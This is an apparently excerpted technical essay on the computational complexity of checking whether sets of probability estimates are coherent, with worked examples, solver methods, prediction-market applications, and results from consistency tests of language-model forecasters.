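Cherniak's figures are correct except for one. Light crosses a proton 10⁻¹³ centimetres wide in about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, not the 2.9 × 10⁻²³ he gives. His total is still right, because 20 billion years contain about 1.9 × 10⁴¹ crossings, just enough to check a truth table for 137 propositions at one row per crossing. With today's estimate of 13.8 billion years for the age of the universe, the limit falls to 136, and a computer a million times faster would raise it by only twenty.

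The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* retells the argument with 140 beliefs, but describes the 1.4 × 10⁴² lines of their truth table as "pairs of beliefs". There are only 9,730 pairs, which any laptop could check. But checking pairs can miss a contradiction among three or more beliefs. For example, "it will rain", "if it rains, the match is off" and "the match is on" are consistent two at a time but contradictory together.

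Cherniak's argument doesn't show that checking consistency is infeasible in general, because it rules out only one crude method, writing out a full truth table. Nobody needs a truth table to see that "it will rain" contradicts "it won't rain", however many other propositions there are. A cleverer method might find every contradiction without checking every line.

### Why nobody expects a fast method for every panel

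Whether such a method exists is a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the length of its input. By a common convention, a problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* calls this convention the Cobham-Edmonds thesis.

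The central problem is satisfiability, which is deciding whether a formula built from yes-or-no variables with "and", "or" and "not" is true under some assignment of true and false to its variables. Checking whether a set of beliefs is consistent is the same problem. It belongs to NP, the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For satisfiability, the proof is the assignment. Stephen Cook, in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971), showed in effect that a polynomial-time method for satisfiability would yield one for every problem in NP. Problems in NP with this property are called NP-complete. Researchers have since found thousands of them, but nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any of them or proved that none exists.

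Deciding whether stated probabilities are coherent is also NP-complete. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved this in 1988, calling the problem probabilistic satisfiability, as Finger (2019) recounts in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*.

Checking coherence is at least as hard as satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some truth assignment makes every formula in a list true. If a model gives each formula probability 1, its answers are coherent exactly when such an assignment exists. If one exists, the distribution that gives it probability 1 reproduces the answers. Conversely, if any distribution reproduces the answers, every assignment with positive probability must make all the formulas true. A fast coherence check would therefore be a fast method for satisfiability.

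The other half shows that the problem is in NP, so every coherent set of answers has a short proof of its coherence. The proof is a distribution that reproduces the answers, and it can be short because only a few of the 2ⁿ atoms need positive probability. If a distribution reproduces k estimates, the probabilities of its atoms satisfy k + 1 linear equations, one for each estimate and one for the total of 1. When more than k + 1 atoms have positive probability, there are more unknowns than equations, so probability can be shifted among these atoms while every equation still holds. Since the total stays the same, the shift lowers the probability of at least one atom, and it can be continued until some atom reaches zero. Repeating this step leaves at most k + 1 atoms. For the 5,050 single and pairwise estimates on 100 unrelated events, 5,051 atoms are enough, out of about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Their probabilities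 can be written with a manageable number of digits because they solve a system of at most 5,051 linear equations.

An example from Finger shows what such a proof looks like. A doctor supposes that every patient with a certain disease has at least two of three genes, but in the data each gene appears in 60 percent of patients. This is incoherent, because the average patient would have 1.8 genes, which is fewer than two. If each gene appeared in 70 percent of patients, the hypothesis would be possible. The proof assigns probability 0.3 to each of the three atoms with exactly two genes and 0.1 to the atom with all three, so each gene has probability 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7.

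There is no equally convenient proof of incoherence. Every incoherent panel has a Dutch book with a short list of bets, but confirming that the bets win whatever happens requires ruling out a loss in each of the 2ⁿ atoms, which can be as hard as the original problem. In the gene example, the average gives a one-line proof. Most complexity theorists doubt that every incoherent panel has a short proof of any kind.

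Finger reports that the problem remains NP-complete when it includes conditional estimates, as long as no constraint combines different conditional probabilities. A stated value for one conditional probability adds one linear equation, so the argument about k + 1 atoms still applies.

### Pairs are already hard

Itamar Pitowsky proved in 1991 that the problem is NP-complete even when the estimates concern only single events and two events occurring together. The difficulty is therefore not limited to long, complicated formulas, which few people ask a model about.

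Map colouring shows why pairs suffice. Deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match is a standard NP-complete problem. Each country has three events, such as "France is red", "France is green" and "France is blue". Suppose a model gives each event probability 1/3, and gives probability 0 to any country having two colours at once and to any two neighbours having the same colour. If some distribution reproduces these answers, then every country has exactly one colour in each atom with positive probability, because its three colours exclude one another and their probabilities add up to 1. No neighbours match in these atoms, so each one is a valid colouring of the map.

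Conversely, if the map has a valid colouring, changing red to green, green to blue and blue to red gives a second valid colouring, and repeating the change gives a third. Giving each of the three colourings probability 1/3 reproduces the model's answers. The answers are therefore coherent exactly when the map has a valid colouring.

The exclusions in this example are trivial to satisfy on their own, by giving no country a colour, but the estimates of 1/3 force every country to have one. Finger mentions more generally that coherence can be NP-complete even for kinds of formula whose ordinary satisfiability is easy to decide.

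Checking estimates for coherence can therefore take much longer than collecting them. For 100 events, a tester can collect all the single and pairwise estimates in an afternoon and still have no method that is guaranteed to determine in reasonable time whether they are coherent.

### Tolerating small errors doesn't help in the worst case

A tester may not care about perfect coherence. Models round their answers, and an arbitrage profit of 0.001 is harmless for most purposes. It might be easier to tell coherent answers from badly incoherent ones than to check coherence exactly.

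Some formulas are made of clauses that join three different events with "or", where any of the events may be negated. For rain in Boston, New York and Chicago, there are eight such clauses, from "rain in Boston, New York or Chicago" to "no rain in Boston, no rain in New York or no rain in Chicago". Exactly one of the eight is false, whatever the weather. If a model gives all eight probability 1, a bettor can sell it an eighth of a ticket on each, collect 1 and pay out 7/8 because seven of the clauses are true, for an arbitrage profit of 1/8.

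With only three events, the contradiction is easy to see. In larger formulas it can be very hard to detect, as Johan Håstad proved in work published in full in 2001. For any small number ε above zero, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true together from formulas in which no assignment makes more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses true. This holds even when the formula is guaranteed to be one of these two kinds.

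Now suppose that a model gives probability 1 to each of the m clauses C₁, …, Cₘ of such a formula. If all the clauses can be true together, the answers are coherent and the arbitrage profit is 0. Otherwise, every atom makes at most 7/8 + ε of the clauses true. A distribution's average over the clauses is a weighted average of these fractions, so for every distribution π

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\pi(C_i)\le\frac78+\varepsilon .$$

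The stated probabilities are all 1, so their average error is at least 1/8 − ε. The largest error is at least as big as the average, so it is also at least 1/8 − ε. The arbitrage profit equals the smallest achievable value of the largest error, so the same bound applies to it. A method that could tell an arbitrage profit of 0 from one of nearly 1/8 would therefore solve Håstad's problem.

For these panels, 1/8 is also the maximum distance from coherence. If every event independently has probability one half, each clause has probability 7/8, so some coherent set of answers is always within 1/8 of the stated ones. It is therefore NP-hard even to distinguish a perfectly coherent panel from one that is almost as incoherent as such a panel can be.

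The difficulty doesn't depend on the model claiming certainty either. If the model gives every clause a probability of 0.99, the arbitrage profit is at most 0.01 when the clauses can all be true together, and at least 0.115 − ε when they can't. A tester who ignores profits up to 0.1 must still distinguish these two cases, so the tolerance doesn't make checking easier in the worst case.

### How much does a worst-case result matter?

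NP-completeness describes how hard the worst panels are. If NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution, as is usually conjectured, then any method that always gives the correct verdict takes more than polynomial time on some panels. The theorem doesn't establish how common those panels are, or whether ordinary questions, such as ones about the weather, would produce one. Programs for satisfiability routinely handle industrial problems with many thousands of variables, so not every large instance is hard.

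It also doesn't establish how many questions make checking infeasible, because tractability in this sense is a property of rates of growth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains. Twenty unrelated events have about a million atoms, and an ordinary computer can handle a linear program of that size. Fifty events have too many atoms for a program to list, but some methods can decide coherence without listing them all.

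Coherence can be easy to achieve even when it is hard to check. A forecaster could keep a fixed list of a thousand complete scenarios and answer every question with the fraction of scenarios in which the event happens. Those answers would be coherent on every panel, however large, because they all come from one distribution. Checking is difficult when the tester can't see how the answers are produced, as with a language model.

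If the conjecture holds, the theorem rules out a general-purpose checker that is guaranteed to return the right verdict quickly for any panel a user submits. A tester who writes the questions can avoid the hard cases by choosing events with few atoms or simple relations. But a pass then applies only to panels of that kind, and the questions people ordinarily ask a model may be related in much more complicated ways.

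## When can an exact answer be had without listing every outcome?

Since k + 1 atoms are enough to reproduce any k coherent estimates, a solver can look for a suitable few without listing every atom. The standard method is column generation, which starts with a few columns of the matrix M, each representing one atom, and adds more as needed.

### Column generation by hand

Suppose a model gives 0.5 for rain in Boston, 0.4 for rain in New York, and 0.95 for rain in at least one of the two. We start with two atoms, rain only in Boston and rain in neither city, and assume for now that nothing else can happen.

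A small linear program finds the distribution on these atoms that makes the largest error as small as possible. It rains in New York in neither atom, so the estimate of 0.4 is off by 0.4 under any distribution, and the other errors can be kept at or below that. By duality, the program also returns a bettor's best bets if only the listed atoms can occur. Here the bettor sells one ticket on rain in New York for 0.40 and pays out in neither atom.

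Next, we look for an unlisted atom in which these bets do worse. The bettor loses 0.60 if it rains in New York, so we add the atom in which it rains only there to the list and run the program again.

| Round | Atoms listed | Largest error | Bettor's best bets | Worst result over all atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Boston, neither | 0.40 | Sell one ticket on New York | −0.60, if it rains in New York |
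| 2 | Only Boston, neither, only New York | 0.0167 | Buy a third of a ticket on each city, sell a third on "at least one" | 0.0167 |

In the second round, no atom gives the bettor less than 0.0167, so the search stops without listing the fourth atom, rain in both cities. With whole tickets, the bettor pays 0.90 in total for a ticket on rain in each city and receives 0.95 for selling a ticket on rain in at least one. Whenever the ticket he sold pays out, at least one of his own does too, so he keeps at least 0.05. Dividing this by the total stake of 3 gives the arbitrage profit of 0.0167.

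If the third answer had been 0.80, the second round would have left an error of 0.033, and the best bets would have lost money if it rained in both cities. Adding the atom for rain in both cities would have brought the error to zero, with probabilities of 0.1 for rain in both cities, 0.4 for only Boston, 0.3 for only New York and 0.2 for neither.

In a large panel nobody can go through the atoms to find the worst one, so the tester gives this job to another solver. Write $y_i=1$ if event i happens and $y_i=0$ if it doesn't. The bets $b_i$ and the stated probabilities $p_i$ are now fixed numbers, and the solver minimizes the bettor's profit

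$$\sum_i b_i\,(y_i-p_i)$$

over all combinations of zeros and ones that the logic allows. For the rain example, the logic consists of three inequalities: $y_{\text{one}}\ge y_{\text{Boston}}$, $y_{\text{one}}\ge y_{\text{New York}}$ and $y_{\text{one}}\le y_{\text{Boston}}+y_{\text{New York}}$, where "one" stands for rain in at least one city. This is an integer program, a linear program whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Alternatively, a satisfiability solver can look for any allowed combination that brings the profit below its current value. These solvers can still take exponential time, but they rule out large blocks of combinations at once.

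The tester can often stop early. The largest error on the listed atoms is an upper limit on the arbitrage profit, because adding atoms can only lower that error. The worst result of the current bets over all atoms is a lower limit on the profit. A positive lower limit proves that the panel is incoherent. If the upper limit falls below what rounding could produce, the tester may also choose to stop.

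Jaumard, Hansen and Poggi de Aragão (1991), in *Column Generation Methods for Probabilistic Logic*, extended the basic problem to handle probability ranges and conditional estimates, and to find the smallest changes that make incoherent values coherent. A conditional estimate adds a row to M listing the profit on the lapsing bet in each atom.

Column generation can also give the range of coherent answers to a question that the tester hasn't asked yet. In *Extending Description Logic EL++ with Linear Constraints on the Probability of Axioms*, Finger (2019) does this for a medical example, looking for the lowest and highest probability that a patient is a suspected dengue case. In the rain example, if the estimates are 0.5 and 0.4, any probability from 0.5 to 0.9 is coherent for "at least one".

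### How large a panel can it handle?

Finger and De Bona (2011), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, start from a different list of atoms. They rank the k events from most to least likely and use the k + 1 atoms in which the top-ranked events happen and the rest don't. These atoms can reproduce any probabilities for the events, but some may be logically impossible. In the rain example, the impossible atom "at least one city, but neither Boston nor New York" gets a probability of 0.45. A satisfiability solver then supplies possible atoms to replace the impossible ones. If this brings the total probability of the impossible atoms to zero, the answers are coherent. Here the answers are incoherent because the total can't go below 0.05, which is also the bettor's gain on whole tickets.

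Finger and De Bona's program solved a coherent panel of 50 estimates, with 400 yes-or-no variables and 400 clauses, in 0.76 seconds. A full list for that panel would have about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ atoms. An incoherent panel of 100 estimates, with 200 variables and 800 clauses, took 29.4 seconds. These are single examples that Finger and De Bona chose from the ranges where problems tend to be easy, so they don't show how long a typical problem takes. For comparison, Finger and De Bona cite work from 1990 and 1991 that handled 140 variables and 300 sentences.

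Much of the improvement came from keeping logical relations out of the linear program. An older version of the method treats each relation as another estimate, with probability 1, and was much slower on the same problems. Finger and De Bona instead give the relations to the satisfiability solver, which leaves the linear program with only k + 1 rows. They also tried translating the whole problem into one satisfiability formula, with the probabilities written in binary, but this became almost impractical around the hardest cases, even with only six estimates.

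To see which panels are hard, they generated random ones with 12 estimates and 150 variables and varied the number of clauses. Nearly every panel was coherent when there were few clauses and incoherent when there were many. In both cases, the program quickly found a distribution or established that none existed. The change came at about 3.9 clauses per variable, and the hard panels were concentrated around that point. Ordinary satisfiability problems with three-event clauses have a similar transition at about 4.3. Estimates add further conditions, so it makes sense that fewer clauses can cause a contradiction.

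*Satisfiability for Probability Modalities* (Finger, Flaminio and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that complicates this picture. It ran column generation on 16,000 random problems with 120 variables. Each problem had three conditions instead of fixed probabilities. A condition required three terms, each a probability or one minus a probability, to add up to at least 1. Only 21 problems hit the two-hour limit, all at or below 4.25 clauses per variable, where more than nine in ten problems still had a solution. Average running times peaked at 2.25 and 4.25 clauses per variable, and problems with a solution generally took longer than those without. So for this kind of problem the hardest cases come just before the transition, and some turn up well before it.

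Random clauses don't much resemble the relations among questions that people ask. In *Implementing an Efficient SAT Solver for a Probabilistic Description Logic*, Klinov and Parsia worked with something closer to a real body of knowledge, and they report that their program, Pronto, can handle about 1,000 probabilistic statements together with an even larger number of logical ones. They also mention that Pronto was used to find the probabilistic inconsistencies in CADIAG-2, a large medical expert system.

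The logic in their setting is too rich to write out as inequalities in advance. Their integer program therefore proposes an atom using an incomplete set of inequalities, and a separate logical reasoner checks whether the atom is possible. If it isn't, the reasoner finds the smallest contradictory parts of it, and the program adds an inequality for each. For example, if the atom has three teams qualifying for two places in a final, the new inequality is $y_1+y_2+y_3\le 2$, which also excludes every other atom with the same mistake.

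In tests of language models, this could let a person judge only the combinations that the solver generates, instead of all 4,950 pairs among a hundred questions. There might still be many combinations to judge, because each round can take several attempts.

### Panels that stay easy

Some panels don't need column generation, because their structure reduces the check to simple arithmetic.

The easiest case is a partition, a set of events where exactly one must happen, such as the possible winners of an election. The probabilities are coherent if and only if none is negative and they add up to 1.

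Questions about successive dates or rising thresholds can be ordered so that each event implies the next. For example, a bill that passes by June has also passed by July, so "the bill passes by June" can't be more likely than "the bill passes by July". The stated probabilities are coherent exactly when they never decrease along this order, so checking a hundred dates takes 99 comparisons.

When questions form a chain, their answers can be checked exactly without listing every outcome, even though the number of outcomes grows exponentially with the chain's length. For example, a model might be asked for the probability of rain in each of 100 cities along a coast, and for the probability of rain in both cities of each neighbouring pair. That makes 199 questions and 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes. For each neighbouring pair, the answers determine a table of four numbers: the probabilities of rain in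 both cities, only in the first, only in the second, and in neither. The 199 answers are coherent exactly when none of the 396 numbers in the 99 tables is negative.

To see why the tables are enough, suppose that a model gives 0.5 for Boston, 0.4 for New York and 0.3 for both, and then 0.5 for Philadelphia and 0.35 for New York and Philadelphia together. Both tables are valid, and they agree that rain in New York has probability 0.4. The chance of rain in Philadelphia given rain in New York is therefore 0.35/0.40 = 0.875. Multiplying this by the 0.30 for Boston and New York gives 0.2625 for rain in all three cities. The other seven atoms work the same way, and further cities can be attached one at a time:

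$$\pi(x_1,\dots,x_{100})=P(x_1,x_2)\,P(x_3\mid x_2)\cdots P(x_{100}\mid x_{99}).$$

Here each $x_i$ records whether it rains in city i. (If some outcome in a shared city has probability zero, the later factors for that outcome can be anything.) This distribution makes rain in Philadelphia independent of rain in Boston once we know whether it rains in New York. Coherence requires only that some distribution reproduces the model's answers, so this independence doesn't have to hold in real weather or in the model's predictions.

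The tables have to agree where they overlap. They will if the tester asks about each city once and uses the answer in both tables. If the tester elicits each table separately and gets 0.4 for New York in one and 0.5 in the other, the probabilities already contradict each other.

The same construction works for a tree, where the chain can branch but never returns to an earlier city. It also works for groups of more than two events, as long as every logical relation falls inside some group. A group of w unrelated events needs a table of 2ʷ numbers, so the amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the largest group. If the model's answers don't fully determine the tables, the entries become the unknowns of a linear program, with equations that make neighbouring tables agree.

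### When the groups form a loop

Suppose the tester also asks for the joint probability of rain in Boston and Philadelphia, and the model gives 0.1. This produces a third valid table: 0.1 for both, 0.4 for only Boston, 0.4 for only Philadelphia and 0.1 for neither. All three tables agree on each city's probability of rain. But rain in New York has probability 0.4, and its joint probability is 0.30 with rain in Boston and 0.35 with rain in Philadelphia, so the probability of rain in all three cities must be at least 0.25. The joint probability for Boston and Philadelphia can't be lower than that, so an answer of 0.1 is incoherent.

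To exploit this, a bettor buys a ticket on New York for 0.40 and one on Boston and Philadelphia for 0.10. He sells one on Boston and New York for 0.30 and one on New York and Philadelphia for 0.35. This leaves him with 0.15, and the tickets he bought always pay at least as much as he owes on the ones he sold. The total stake is 4, so the arbitrage profit is 0.15/4 = 0.0375.

Nikolai Vorob'ev published the general condition in 1962. Agreement on the overlaps guarantees a global distribution, regardless of the numbers in the tables, exactly when the groups can be ordered so that whatever each group shares with the earlier groups combined lies within one of them. A chain satisfies this because each new pair shares only one city with the pair before it. The triangle doesn't, because whichever pair comes last shares both its cities with the earlier pairs, but neither earlier pair contains both.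 A panel that fails the condition can still be coherent. If the model had answered 0.3 for Boston and Philadelphia, its answers would have been coherent, but agreement between the tables wouldn't have been enough to prove it.

Loops also occur among claims without probabilities. Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024), in *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, give the example of "the earth is flat", "the earth has a blue sky" and "flat planets have red skies", which cannot all be true, although any two can. They propose having a language model rate the consistency of small groups of claims, then using sheaf theory, the mathematics of combining local information, to judge the consistency of the whole set. They warn that the problem becomes infeasible if too many groups of claims are too heavily connected.

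A single loop takes little computation to handle if the tester uses larger groups. If the 100 cities lie around a lake, with the last next to the first, each group can consist of city 1 and two neighbouring cities. The 98 groups, each with a table of eight numbers, satisfy Vorob'ev's condition. The answers no longer determine the tables, but the tester can find out whether the answers are coherent by solving a linear program with 784 unknowns.

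The computation grows as more events are linked. Suppose the 100 cities form a ten-by-ten grid, and the tester asks about every pair of neighbours in a row or column. If the cities are numbered row by row, any two neighbours fall within a run of eleven consecutive numbers. It is then enough to use 90 groups of eleven, each with a table of 2,048 unknowns, for a total of 184,320, which is large but still feasible. But if the tester asks for the joint probability of every pair among the 100 cities, the only possible group is the whole panel, with 2¹⁰⁰ atoms.

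### An application in prediction markets

Operators of prediction markets face the same problem with real money. In a combinatorial market, people trade tickets on many related events, such as a party winning Florida, Ohio, or both. If the market maker's prices are incoherent, traders can take a sure profit from the operator without contributing any information.

Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock proposed a compromise in 2012. Their market maker divides the tickets into small groups, prices each group coherently, and imposes a chosen list of linear inequalities between groups. For example, the price of "Florida and Ohio" may not exceed the price of "Florida". When a trade breaks one of these inequalities, the market maker places the bets that profit from the violation, which moves the prices until they satisfy the inequality again. They tested the method on survey data with hundreds of thousands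 of predictions about the 2008 US presidential election. The method is fast, but it doesn't remove contradictions that the chosen inequalities don't cover.

Kroer and colleagues (2016) used integer programming to remove the rest in bets on the 2010 American college basketball tournament, whose 63 games have 2⁶³ possible outcomes, or about 9 × 10¹⁸. An integer program can describe these outcomes compactly because every game has one winner and a team can win in a later round only if it won in the earlier ones.

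Their method looks for the nearest coherent prices, measured by the Bregman divergence that matches the market's pricing rule. At each step, the integer-programming solver finds the outcome that would reduce the distance fastest, and the method moves its estimate part of the way towards that outcome. Every estimate is coherent because it is a weighted average of outcomes. Column generation uses the same kind of search, but the aim here is to correct the prices as well as test them. Kroer and colleagues found that the method was practical on this data and made the prices more accurate.

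Simple rules can also speed up an exact check. *Merging the Local and Global Approaches to Probabilistic Satisfiability* (2004) uses rules for small sets of sentences to narrow the range of each probability. Column generation then reaches the exact answer more quickly. The exact answer also shows whether the rules had already found the best possible ranges.

### Worst cases and wrong logic

These methods can still be slow in the worst case. Finger notes that column generation always terminates, but nobody has found a polynomial limit on the number of rounds, which could in principle grow like 2ᵏ for k estimates. Finding a new atom in each round is also NP-complete in general. A tester who runs out of time still has the upper and lower limits from the last completed round, though they may be too far apart to be useful.

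The method also depends on correct logical relations, which are easier to obtain for a basketball tournament than for a hundred questions from different users, but it makes mistakes easier to find. If a panel of 50 estimates passes, the solver can return a distribution on at most 51 atoms, few enough for a person to read through and, provided the questions are clear, judge whether each is possible. If all of them are, the panel is coherent, even if the tester overlooked some relations. If one is impossible, the tester adds the missing relation and resumes the search. If a panel fails, the tester needs to check only the relations among the events in the bets.

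## What do small fixed checks test, and what can they miss?

Many tests of language models apply one rule of probability at a time to a tuple of two to four questions, rather than checking a whole panel. With so few questions the arithmetic is easy, and a tester can repeat it on thousands of tuples. Paleka and colleagues assembled ten such checks in 2024 and used them on eight language models from that year. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, published the work in 2025.

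### The ten rules

| Check | Questions in the tuple | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not-A | P(A) + P(not-A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | A; B, which means the same | P(A) = P(B) |
| Consequence | A; B, which follows from A | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| And | A; B; A and B | max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) |
| Or | A; B; A or B | max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(P(A) + P(B), 1) |
| AndOr | A; B; A and B; A or B | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
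| But | A; B but not A; A or B | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Cond | A; B given A; A and B | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| CondCond | A; B given A; C given A and B; all three | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(all three) |
| ExpEvidence | A; B; A given B; A given not-B | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not-B) × (1 − P(B)) |

Cond and CondCond are the product rule for two and three events, and ExpEvidence is the law of total probability.

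For nine of the ten checks, the answers in a tuple are coherent if and only if they satisfy the rule, so the check is exact for those few questions. AndOr is the exception, because incoherent answers can satisfy its equation. If a model gives 0.5 to A, 0.5 to B, 0.7 to "A and B" and 0.3 to "A or B", both sides of the equation equal 1, but "A and B" can't be more likely than A. The And check would catch this if the tester ran it on the same answers.

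### The range for a joint estimate

The And check gives a range instead of a single correct value. Suppose a model gives 0.7 for rain in Boston and 0.6 for rain in New York. Rain in both cities can't be more likely than rain in New York, so the model's estimate for both should be at most 0.6. The chance of a dry day is 0.3 in Boston and 0.4 in New York, so the chance that at least one city stays dry is at most 0.7. The estimate for rain in both should therefore be at least 0.3.

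Both limits are possible, as these two distributions show:

| Joint estimate | Both cities | Only Boston | Only New York | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |

Averaging the two distributions in different proportions gives every value in between. A joint estimate of 0.35 is therefore coherent and passes the check, even though it implies that rain in one city makes rain in the other less likely, which would be strange for two cities on the same coast. If the cities were independent, the joint probability would be 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

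The width of the range is the smallest of P(A), P(B), 1 − P(A) and 1 − P(B). It is 0.3 in this example, and would be 0.05 if the probability for Boston were 0.95. The check is therefore much stricter when the model is nearly certain about one of the events.

### From single questions to tuples

Paleka and colleagues started from two sets of yes-or-no questions about events in mid-2024. They took 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold, and used language models to write another 1,000 from news articles. Because the answer to most questions taken straight from the news is "yes", a model also wrote variants, for example by replacing a Tesla software upgrade in China with a Ford upgrade in the United States. A different model, which had internet access, looked up what had happened, with an error rate below 5 percent.

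OpenAI's GPT-4o then built tuples from these base questions. A single question is enough for Negation. For And, GPT-4o took two questions, wrote a third about whether both events would happen, and combined the resolution criteria of the original two.

Most random pairs of questions make odd combinations. In the prompt's example, someone might ask whether Donald Trump will win the election and US growth will exceed 3.5 percent, but probably wouldn't ask whether he will win and the men's deadlift record will be broken. A model therefore scored 2,000 candidate combinations for relevance from 0 to 10, and the test used only the highest-scoring ones.

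A further call to the model rejected tuples whose questions weren't related as intended. One example in the verification prompt pairs "at least half of the world's population will live in Asia by 2050" with "Asia will have at least 3 billion residents by 2050". The second follows from the first only under an assumption about the size of the world's population. Without this step, a coherent model could fail the Consequence check.

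Each forecaster, meaning a model with a particular way of prompting it, answered every question in a separate query. Most forecasters answered 5,000 tuples, 500 for each check. OpenAI's o1-preview answered only 50 per check because it was expensive.

### How often did a 2024 model fail?

The table shows how often o1-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, failed each check. As before, a failure means a logarithmic-market metric of at least 0.01. The last two columns give the correlation, across forecasters, between the average violation on a check and the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts against the actual outcomes.

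| Check | Failures, websites | Failures, news | Correlation with error, websites | Correlation with error, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| AndOr | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Cond | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
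| CondCond | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| ExpEvidence | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | – | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The failure rates don't show which rules are hardest for the model, because some rules are easier to satisfy by chance. An answer can fall anywhere in a range and still pass Consequence or And, but to pass Negation it must be within the tolerance of a single value. Negation and Paraphrase also have almost the same failure rate, so the model may simply give a different number each time someone asks about the same event, whether or not the question contains a "not".

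### Do more coherent models forecast better?

In this study the two usually went together, but how closely depended on the check. Cond had the highest correlation on the website questions, 0.92, and its correlation on the news questions was 0.71. The correlation for Negation was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other.

The comparison included at most fourteen forecasters, since Paleka and colleagues left out any that did worse than answering 50 percent to everything. With so few, the usual formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.87 for the combined correlation of 0.62. For the correlation of 0.92 for Cond on the website questions, the interval is about 0.76 to 0.97. The intervals for the negative correlations all include zero. These intervals are probably too narrow, because several forecasters were the same model with two different prompts. The correlation of 0.92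 is also the highest of many, so it is probably partly due to luck.

Coherence may also be a proxy for general ability. Paleka and colleagues point out that better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. They correlated the Brier score with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test unrelated to forecasting. The correlations were 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks combined. A tester who already knows a model's MMLU results may therefore learn only a little more about its accuracy from the combined score.

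### Later results

Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 tuples about events up to 2028, whose outcomes were unknown at the time. GPT-4o, prompted to reason before answering, failed 66 percent of the Cond tuples, 49 percent of the Negation tuples and 7 percent of the Consequence tuples. Its average market metric over the ten checks was 0.029.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) ran the same tuples on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, before and after training it on about 52,000 forecasting questions from the news. The training rewarded correct answers and well-judged confidence, but not coherence. The average metric improved by 15 percent, falling from 0.031 to 0.026. The main text gives the improvement as 44 percent, which doesn't match the paper's own table of the ten checks. Violations fell by 75 percent on And and by 67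 percent on Consequence. But on Negation, which tests consistency between an event and its opposite, they rose by 46 percent, from 0.043 to 0.063, even though the model had become a better forecaster. A tester who had used only Negation would have concluded that the training made the model less coherent.

Negation also remains a problem for some newer models. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a given label applied to a text and, separately, whether it didn't. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum was off by an average of 0.293 when they came from token probabilities and 0.122 when the model stated them.

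### Repairing the answers

The calculation behind the market metric also produces the nearest coherent answers, so a program could return those in place of the model's own. Paleka and colleagues built such a program, called ArbitrageForecaster. Suppose someone asks it about rain in Boston and it uses the Paraphrase check. It writes a paraphrase of the question and puts both versions to the model, which answers, say, 0.7 and 0.4. It then returns the probability p whose odds are the geometric mean of the two:

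$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\sqrt{\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}}\approx 1.25,\qquad p\approx 0.555.$$

The program's answers can still fail the Paraphrase check, because if someone asks it the paraphrase, it will write a paraphrase of that. If the model gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three successive wordings, the program returns about 0.55 for the first and 0.65 for the second.

Running the program on its own output can shrink such gaps, but each round multiplies the number of model calls. A repair that uses all ten checks takes 49 calls per question, so four rounds would take 49⁴, or about 5.8 million. Paleka and colleagues estimate that this would cost around $2,500 per question, even with the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini. They therefore tested repairs based on only one or two checks. The table gives the average market metric on the news questions before any repair and after four rounds.

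| | No repair | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and Paraphrase | ExpEvidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Cond | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| All ten combined | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
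| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Every repair improved results on the check it was based on. The Negation repair cut failures on the Negation check from 43 to 9 percent, but failures on the And check rose from 20 to 65 percent, and the forecasts became less accurate.

For example, suppose a model gives 0.5 to rain in Boston and 0.5 to no rain there, and the same for New York. It gives 0.3 to rain in both cities, which is within the range the And check allows, but only 0.2 to "it won't rain in both", which implies 0.8 for rain in both. The Negation repair leaves the single-city probabilities at 0.5 and combines 0.3 and 0.8 into 0.57 for rain in both cities. This is higher than the probability of rain in Boston, so the And check, which passed before the repair, now fails.

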